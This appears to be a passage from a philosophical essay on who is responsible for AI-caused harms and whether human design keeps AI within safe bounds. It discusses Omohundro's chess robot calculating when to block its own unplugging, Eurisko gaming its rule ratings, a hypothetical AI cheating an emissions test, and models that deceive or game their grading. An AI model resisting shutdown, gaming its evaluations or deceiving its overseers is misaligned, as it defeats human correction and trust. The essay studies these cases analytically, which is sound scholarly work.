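Johnson and Verdicchio call the combination of user, designer and artefact "triadic agency". By "user" they mean whoever commissions the artefact. Here the users were the senior managers, who wanted a car that performed well and passed the test, and the designers were the engineers. The fraud needed managers, engineers and software, but Johnson and Verdicchio hold only the people responsible. The managers said the engineers had acted on their own, but Johnson and Verdicchio point out that the managers had set the goals and made engineers afraid to admit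 they could not meet them.

Johnson and Verdicchio restrict responsibility to people because they think its purpose is to motivate. People who expect to answer for what they do are more likely to take care. This reason does not quite exclude machines, because feedback can change what they do too. Johnson noted in 2014 that Thomas Hellström, another writer on robots, had compared praise and blame to the feedback robots receive in reinforcement learning. Johnson and Verdicchio therefore also need their claim that machines have no intentions, for which they admit they have no decisive proof.

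Responsibility for the Volkswagen emissions fraud is easy to assign, because on the usual account the engineers wrote the software to cheat. So Johnson and Verdicchio imagine a future Volkswagen whose managers tell an AI to get a car through the test without making it more expensive. The AI comes up with the same trick and reports success. In their view, the AI cannot be malicious or negligent because it has no intentions. They would ask whether the managers had told the AI's builders that it must obey the law, and whether the builders had asked what the AI was for. If another AI had built it, they would trace the chain of builders back to a person.

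Tracing the causes of a harm backward will always lead to a person eventually, but that person may not be responsible. The miners who dug the iron for the cars, for example, also contributed to the fraud. People further back in the chain could have known less about what would happen, and Johnson and Verdicchio admit that this would make responsibility hard to attribute. Their method does work for the imagined Volkswagen case, because after the real scandal, any manager who gives an AI such an order without mentioning the law has had fair warning.

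### Many hands

Responsibility can also be hard to assign when many people are involved. Over two years in the 1980s, a computer-controlled radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses to six patients, contributing to the deaths of three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists software errors, inadequate testing, a badly designed interface, exaggerated claims about reliability and poor follow-up of accident reports as contributing factors. One operator had become so used to cryptic error messages, most unrelated to patient safety, that she tended to ignore them. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who analysed the accidents, found it hard to blame any single person, a difficulty philosophers call the problem of many hands.

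Johnson replies that each person is accountable for their own contribution. Investigators can ask whether the design was adequate, the parts met their specifications, the instructions were clear and the users followed them. This approach suits the Therac-25 case, where several people did their work badly. It helps less if forty people each take a small, reasonable risk and the risks combine to kill someone. All forty can justify what they did, so no individual is left to answer for the death. The company could answer for it, and Johnson does allow that groups as well as individuals can be accountable, but she does not say what a company owes when none of its staff did wrong.

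The advice to "follow the humans" can also lead people to blame whoever is easiest to find, who may not be the person responsible. Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for people, such as pilots and maintenance staff, who take the blame for systems they barely control because they were nearest to the accident.

### Blame, accountability, liability and prevention

The question is difficult partly because "responsible" can mean several things. Blaming people means saying that they did wrong. Holding them accountable means demanding an explanation, which may show that they did nothing wrong. Holding them liable means making them pay for the harm. People can also be responsible in the sense that they have a duty to prevent harm.

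Johnson's argument does not guarantee that someone will be to blame. If a careful designer could not have known what her machine would do, the usual conditions still excuse her. But someone who is not to blame may still have obligations. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would be wrong to blame him, but people would be shocked if he shrugged and drove on. The designer of the robot that blocked the heater likewise owes the family an explanation and an effort to find out what went wrong.

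Johnson's argument is strongest on accountability. Even if nobody can explain why a machine did what it did, someone can usually explain why the company released it, how the engineers tested it and what they did about the first complaints. However, she shows only that people can demand these explanations, not that they will get them. In the 1990s, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum observed that software companies claimed ownership of their programs while using licence agreements to disclaim responsibility for how well they worked.

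Johnson rejects the excuse that the technology makes it impossible to hold anyone liable, but legislators and courts still have to decide who pays. Nissenbaum warned that payment should not replace an explanation of the harm, because once one party has paid, everyone else may feel they no longer have to answer for it.

The duty to prevent harm is also fairly secure, because it applies while people still have choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a programmer whose job was to write code for raising and lowering an X-ray device on a pole. He did not consider that a patient might be underneath, and the device later crushed one. His duty included considering who might be in the room, as well as how the device moved. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 now impose duties of this general kind on large AI developers, such as publishing safety frameworks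 and reporting serious incidents. These laws show that governments can assign duties in advance, as Johnson said, but they do not settle who is to blame for a harm that nobody could have foreseen.

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci draw similar distinctions, but they find a gap in each of four kinds of responsibility: culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility, which is the duty to prevent harm. The gap in active responsibility opens when the people who design, control or use a system are unaware of their obligations, or lack the ability or motivation to meet them. Johnson's argument does not close this gap, because a duty does not prevent harm if the people who have it don't know about it.

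Their remedy draws on earlier work by Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven. It requires an organisation to arrange its machines and staff so that at least one person understands the system well enough, and is morally aware enough, to be fairly held responsible. Johnson and Verdicchio look for a responsible person after the harm, whereas this approach makes sure there is one before anybody switches the machine on. That is an improvement, although a cynical company could meet the requirement by appointing a scapegoat. The person would also need the power to stop the machine.

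### Whether machines are only instruments

The philosopher David Gunkel thinks that views like Johnson's depend on an old picture of technology as a tool that people use well or badly. That picture fits a corkscrew, but a self-driving car replaces the driver rather than the car. In 2016, American regulators told Google that they would treat its driving system as the legal driver. That year, a program called AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go with moves its programmers could not have predicted. Gunkel thinks such programs are hard to fit into the old picture, though he does not conclude that they are moral agents. He also thinks that holding developers responsible for everything a learning machine does could discourage them from building one.

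This criticism of Johnson is only partly fair. She has always denied that technology is neutral, and Gunkel also puts her among the writers who spread responsibility across people and machines. Neither the criticism nor that grouping quite fits her view, because she gives machines a share of the agency but none of the responsibility. She would also welcome more caution from developers, which Gunkel concedes might be good, as it is in the testing of medicines.

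Gunkel is more persuasive about how people avoid responsibility. When Microsoft's Twitter bot began posting racial slurs, a spokesperson blamed the users who had taught it to. A vice-president later apologised, but in Gunkel's reading he took responsibility only for failing to anticipate what happened and attributed the tweets themselves to the bot. A company can therefore explain itself in public and still choose what it takes responsibility for. Gunkel adds that when many parties act together, each can pass responsibility to another, and that after the financial crisis of 2008 no one was left responsible. Volkswagen's managers similarly tried to shift responsibility to their engineers.

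### Accountability as a social practice

Johnson's later work is more directly about how people hold one another to account. In *Algorithmic Accountability in the Making*, Johnson (2022) argues that public demands for accountability focus too narrowly on algorithms and their opacity. She treats accountability as a social practice. If she is right, publishing a program's code will not make anyone accountable unless someone can ask questions about it and act on the answers. In *Ethical AI Is Not about AI* (2023), she and Verdicchio question the idea that engineers can simply add ethics to AI. They consider whether ethics is computational at all, and suggest that social conventions and practices might connect ethics to AI.

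It is hard to tell how much other writers owe to her. Her influence is clear in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which uses her 2006 argument against Floridi and Sanders, who wanted to call some software a moral agent. It is also clear in Gunkel, who treats her as both an opponent and a source. Cooper and Moss (2022) share her interest in accountability for systems that learn from data, but they build on Nissenbaum's work from the 1990s, so any agreement with Johnson is weak evidence of her influence. She did not end the debate either. In *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, Porter (2021) still asks who, if anyone, is responsible for such harms.

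The question has become more practical since then. In *The accountability vacuum*, Medsker and Virmani (2026) describe AI agents that delete databases, advise patients and produce legal documents, where mistakes cannot simply be undone. They argue that regulation and the law are not ready for these agents, and they suggest actions that could close the gap. They may not have drawn on Johnson, but she said much the same in 2014, that if there is a gap, it is because people have left it open.

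## Whether human design keeps AI within safe bounds

Holding someone responsible after an accident does not prevent the accident. In 2017 Johnson and Verdicchio also argued that alarm about AI was overdone because designers set the limits of what a machine can do, however hard its behaviour is to predict. They applied this to a thought experiment about a chess robot, which they believed would frighten only people who forget that somebody built the robot.

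### The chess robot

In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) imagines a robot whose only goal is to win as many chess games as it can against good players. He argues that it would try to stop people from unplugging it, even though nobody has told it to protect itself.

For example, suppose the robot will win 100 more games if it keeps running and none if someone switches it off. A roboticist is walking towards the plug, and the robot's program estimates a 90 per cent chance that she will pull it. If the robot does nothing, its expected score is 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 0, or 10 wins. If it can block her, and doing so takes the time it needs to win five games, its expected score is 95. A program that picks the plan with the highest expected score will therefore block her.

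More generally, let N be the number of wins remaining, p the chance that she pulls the plug, and c the number of wins the robot would lose by blocking her. Blocking scores higher whenever p × N is greater than c. With 100 wins remaining and a 1 per cent chance, the robot would leave her alone, because it would average 99 wins that way and get only 95 by blocking her. With a million wins remaining and the same loss from blocking, a chance of one in 100,000 would be enough for it to block her.

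The robot's calculation contains nothing like a fear of death. In his *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), Omohundro called such tendencies "analogous to human drives", but by a drive he means a subgoal that helps with almost any goal, and that a system will act on unless something in its design contradicts it. By the same reasoning, the robot has a motive to get money for chess books and to resist anyone who wants it to play draughts as well. Johnson and Verdicchio complain that he starts with a metaphor but ends up treating the robot's self-protection as if it were human. His language invites this complaint, especially when he compares the robot to a paranoid sociopath, but the calculation gives the same result without the metaphor.

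Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, writes that his nine-year-old nephew can follow the logic by which a chess robot would resist being unplugged, though some people at his early lectures stood up red in the face to object. The logic is easy, but it applies only if the robot's score counts future games, its program represents the plug and the person near it, and it can affect what she does. An ordinary chess program searches through board positions, none of which includes a plug, so it will never resist, however well it plays. Benson-Tilsen and Soares, in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, found Omohundro's arguments "intuitively compelling" but "primarily philosophical", and set out to make them formal.

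### What somebody has to supply

Johnson and Verdicchio think the story leaves out most of what a robot would need to kill someone. It would need sensors to locate the person and its own parts, an arm that could hold a weapon, and software to control the arm. Playing chess requires very little of this, so somebody must have added the rest. Somebody must also have supplied the goal of playing chess whatever the consequences. If another machine supplied it, Johnson and Verdicchio say that the chain of designers still ends with a human. They call the idea of a machine that acts without a suitable command in its software "nothing short of magic".

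Much of this is right. A program with no arm can't stab anyone, and engineers who give a robot more strength and reach than its job requires are being reckless. Omohundro would agree, because he ends by urging designers to build machines with cooperative goals and society to create laws for them. In the example above, a designer could subtract 200 points for hurting or obstructing a person. Blocking the roboticist would then score −105, so the robot would let her unplug it.

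Both sides think that design matters, but they disagree about whether well-meaning designers can count on having set the right limits. Johnson and Verdicchio make a damaging concession on this point. They say that the instruction to pull a trigger must be in the robot's memory, put there either directly by a programmer or "indirectly by means of machine learning". No programmer wrote the learned kind of instruction, and perhaps nobody has ever read it. A planning program doesn't even need a separate instruction for each action, because it works out the steps itself.

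### Traceable is not the same as foreseen

Suppose programmers design a navigation app to find the quickest route. One morning a crash closes the main road, and the app sends 400 lorries down a village lane past a primary school. Human choices led to this, since people wrote the app and chose speed as its goal. But nobody decided to send lorries down that lane, and the programmers may never have heard of the village.

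In *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy describes Eurisko, a program Doug Lenat developed in the late 1970s that could change its own rules as it searched for interesting discoveries. When Lenat left it running overnight, he often found in the morning that it had stopped working. It had changed its rules so that making no errors counted as much as making discoveries, and it could avoid errors by doing nothing. Another time, a rule appeared that searched for highly rated rules and listed itself among those that had proposed them. It earned a very high rating without contributing anything.

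All of this was traceable to Lenat, who wrote the program, but he learned about it only when he came in the next day. He fixed the problem by separating the code that scored the rules from the code that Eurisko could modify. This is the kind of limit that Johnson and Verdicchio have in mind, and Lenat knew where to put it because he had seen the program fail. He lost a night's computing, but designers can't rely on learning from failure if the first failure might kill someone.

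Johnson and Verdicchio later imagined a similar case themselves, a Volkswagen AI of 2018 that cheats on an emissions test although nobody asked it to.

Yampolskiy also offers a less convincing thought experiment. Scientists order a superintelligent machine to make all people happy, and it looks for the fastest or easiest way to do so. It might kill everyone, lobotomize them, surgically fix their faces in a smile, or give them a daily cocktail of drugs. Johnson and Verdicchio reply that existing machines "choose" only by carrying out programmed processes, which is different from human freedom of action. But Yampolskiy's machine could do harm without that freedom, just by searching for the easiest way to satisfy the literal words. The assumption that a very capable machine would take the words literally is dated, since today's language models can explain why people who ask for happiness don't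 want lobotomies. There is still the worry that a system may understand what people meant and pursue something else because its training rewarded that.

Even if every harm can be traced to a person, that does not show how likely the harm is. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) make this point in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* about what they call the argument from human frailty. Its defenders think AI can threaten humanity only through human failings such as carelessness and malice, so people should work on those failings and not worry much about superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues give a counterexample in which scattered researchers each act sensibly but produce results that are dangerous when combined. A defender can answer that failing to coordinate is also a human failing, but then every harm from any technology results from human failings, and the claim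 is trivially true.

Swoboda and colleagues do not cite Johnson, but their objection applies to the chain of designers that she and Verdicchio describe. Even if the chess robot killed its owner, the chain would still lead back to a person, so the chain is no reason to expect the robot not to kill its owner.

### How much a limit rules out

Johnson and Verdicchio make a stronger point about limits when they argue that we can know a Roomba won't fly without predicting its path. But a real limit can still rule out very little.

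A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it can produce 100,000^1,000, or 10^5,000, different answers that are 1,000 tokens long. Its designers fixed the vocabulary and the length, and the model can't exceed either. Nearly all of those answers are gibberish, but the rest include every computer program, forged letter and piece of medical advice, good or bad, that fits in 1,000 tokens.

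At any moment a Roomba can make only a few movements, but even four possible movements allow about 10^602 different sequences of 1,000 steps. The Roomba is safe because its owner can be sure, without examining each sequence, that all of them leave a small vacuum cleaner somewhere on the floor. Nobody can be sure in the same way that every possible text is harmless, because a text's effect depends on who reads it or which computer runs it, so the Twitter bot was not safe just because it stayed within its limits.

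The other limit Johnson and Verdicchio rely on is the machine's body. A company that trains a general-purpose language model doesn't settle what body it will have, because someone else may later connect it to a robot. Johnson and Verdicchio would point out that this is a human decision too. But whoever connects the model may know little about how the developers trained it, and the developers may know nothing about the robot. In their chess robot example, Johnson and Verdicchio imagined one designer who could see both the training and the robot.

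### Replies to the 2017 papers

Few writers have answered the two papers by name. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, even Yampolskiy (2021), whose happiness machine the papers had attacked, cites *AI Anxiety* only in a long list of dismissive labels, where "sociotechnical blindness" appears alongside "technopanic" and "Terminator-like fantasies". This is unfair, because "sociotechnical blindness" names a specific omission that a writer could correct.

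Yampolskiy comes closer to their argument when he answers the AI researcher Yann LeCun. LeCun wrote that evolution gave people the desire to control resources and influence others, and that engineers have no reason to build that desire into machines. Yampolskiy replies in one sentence that LeCun ignores research showing that such drives appear for economic and game-theoretic reasons. He cites Omohundro's research, so his reply will not persuade anyone who already doubts Omohundro.

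Yampolskiy has a better answer to the argument that AI must get good at doing what people mean to survive development and the market. He points out that a product can be better than its rivals without being good, and cites most existing software as evidence. The same point could be made to Johnson and Verdicchio, since limits that people design are only as good as the designers' work. Yampolskiy concludes that developers should have to prove their AI safe, at release and for as long as anyone uses it. Johnson and Verdicchio could accept that, as they want the public to watch whoever decides that an AI has been tested enough.

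Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) are more sympathetic. In *AI going rogue?*, which cites *Reframing AI Discourse*, they review 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. They find that many describe AI in human terms, some tie the loss of control to machines becoming conscious or self-aware, and few discuss infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies. So Johnson and Verdicchio's complaint about confused ideas of autonomy is true of part of the literature, though still not of Omohundro, whose robot needs no self-awareness in that sense. The review leaves out books and blogs, where much of the debate has taken place.

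### Chances to intervene

Designers who can't foresee everything might still notice a danger in time. Johnson and Verdicchio suggest this when they say that people will have to make a great many decisions before any futuristic AI exists. Swoboda and colleagues examine a more explicit version, which they call the checkpoints argument. People could refuse to build a superintelligence at all, as the psychologist Steven Pinker advises. They could also refuse to automate the whole economy, so that the machine would still depend on human workers, refuse to give it access to weapons, or switch it off.

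Swoboda and colleagues doubt that checkpoints would help much once someone has built a superintelligence. By definition it would be far better than people at planning and persuasion, so they think it would prepare for attempts to stop it. This inference is hasty. If the definition guarantees that the machine will overcome every obstacle, no evidence about an actual safeguard could count against their claim, which is then as empty as the one about human frailty.

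They are more persuasive about the decision to build it. For that decision to keep AI safe, people would have to recognise that the next system was dangerous, and competitors would have to agree to hold back. But new abilities have surprised developers, and when the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading lab joined.

Some people hope that AI will fail in small ways first and that developers will learn from those failures, as Lenat did. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, answer that nobody knows how fast AI will improve or how it will fail, so it is prudent to prepare for the worst case. That is sensible, but small failures can still help as warnings if they come first, someone notices them and the developers then fix the cause.

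Suppose a company plans to release a new model, but its tests show that the model deceives people more often than the last one did. The company decides to hold it back.

The model's deception would support Johnson's critics, since the company's own training produced it unintentionally. The decision to withhold the model would support Johnson, because people set the standards, read the test results and acted on them. However, people imposed this limit after the model's design had gone wrong, rather than building it into the design, and they could do so only because the tests had caught the problem.

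Johnson and Verdicchio accepted that human decisions would become more distant from what machines do, and this matters most when machines help to design other machines. Swoboda and colleagues note that progress in AI can come from AI, or from people and AI working together. The chain of design still leads back to supervisors who can reject the machines' work, but they can only reject mistakes they notice, and each of them has more to check as the machines' share of the work grows. They may also come to rely on machines for some of the checking.

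### A warning and a more hopeful view

Omohundro's chess robot has an explicit score to maximise. Developers train language models by rewarding answers that score well, which reinforces whatever habits produced them. The resulting model may not maximise anything, so reasoning based on the chess robot is a less reliable guide to its behaviour. But its developers have less direct control over its aims than someone who writes a score by hand.

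Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, described in *What failure looks like* (2019) how training could go wrong. Training pushes a system towards whatever people can measure, which may not be what they want. It might also produce systems that seek influence and score well in training as a way to get it. Johnson could reply that people do the grading and can change it. But they may not realise they need to, because a model that games the grading gets good marks.

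Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan are closer to Johnson. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that the effects of AI will depend on how fast people and organisations adopt it, and they expect adoption to take decades. They are sceptical of the idea of superintelligence and think people can stay in control of advanced AI. They want policymakers to concentrate on resilience, society's ability to limit harm and recover from it. This is a safer position than Johnson and Verdicchio's because it prepares for cases where designers haven't set the right limits.

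*AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply to that essay, disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can rely on controlling it without also aligning it (getting it to pursue what its developers intend). Slow adoption by hospitals and banks will delay any harm that AI might do there, but it will do much less to delay a danger that begins inside an AI company, which can use a new model before anyone else has it.
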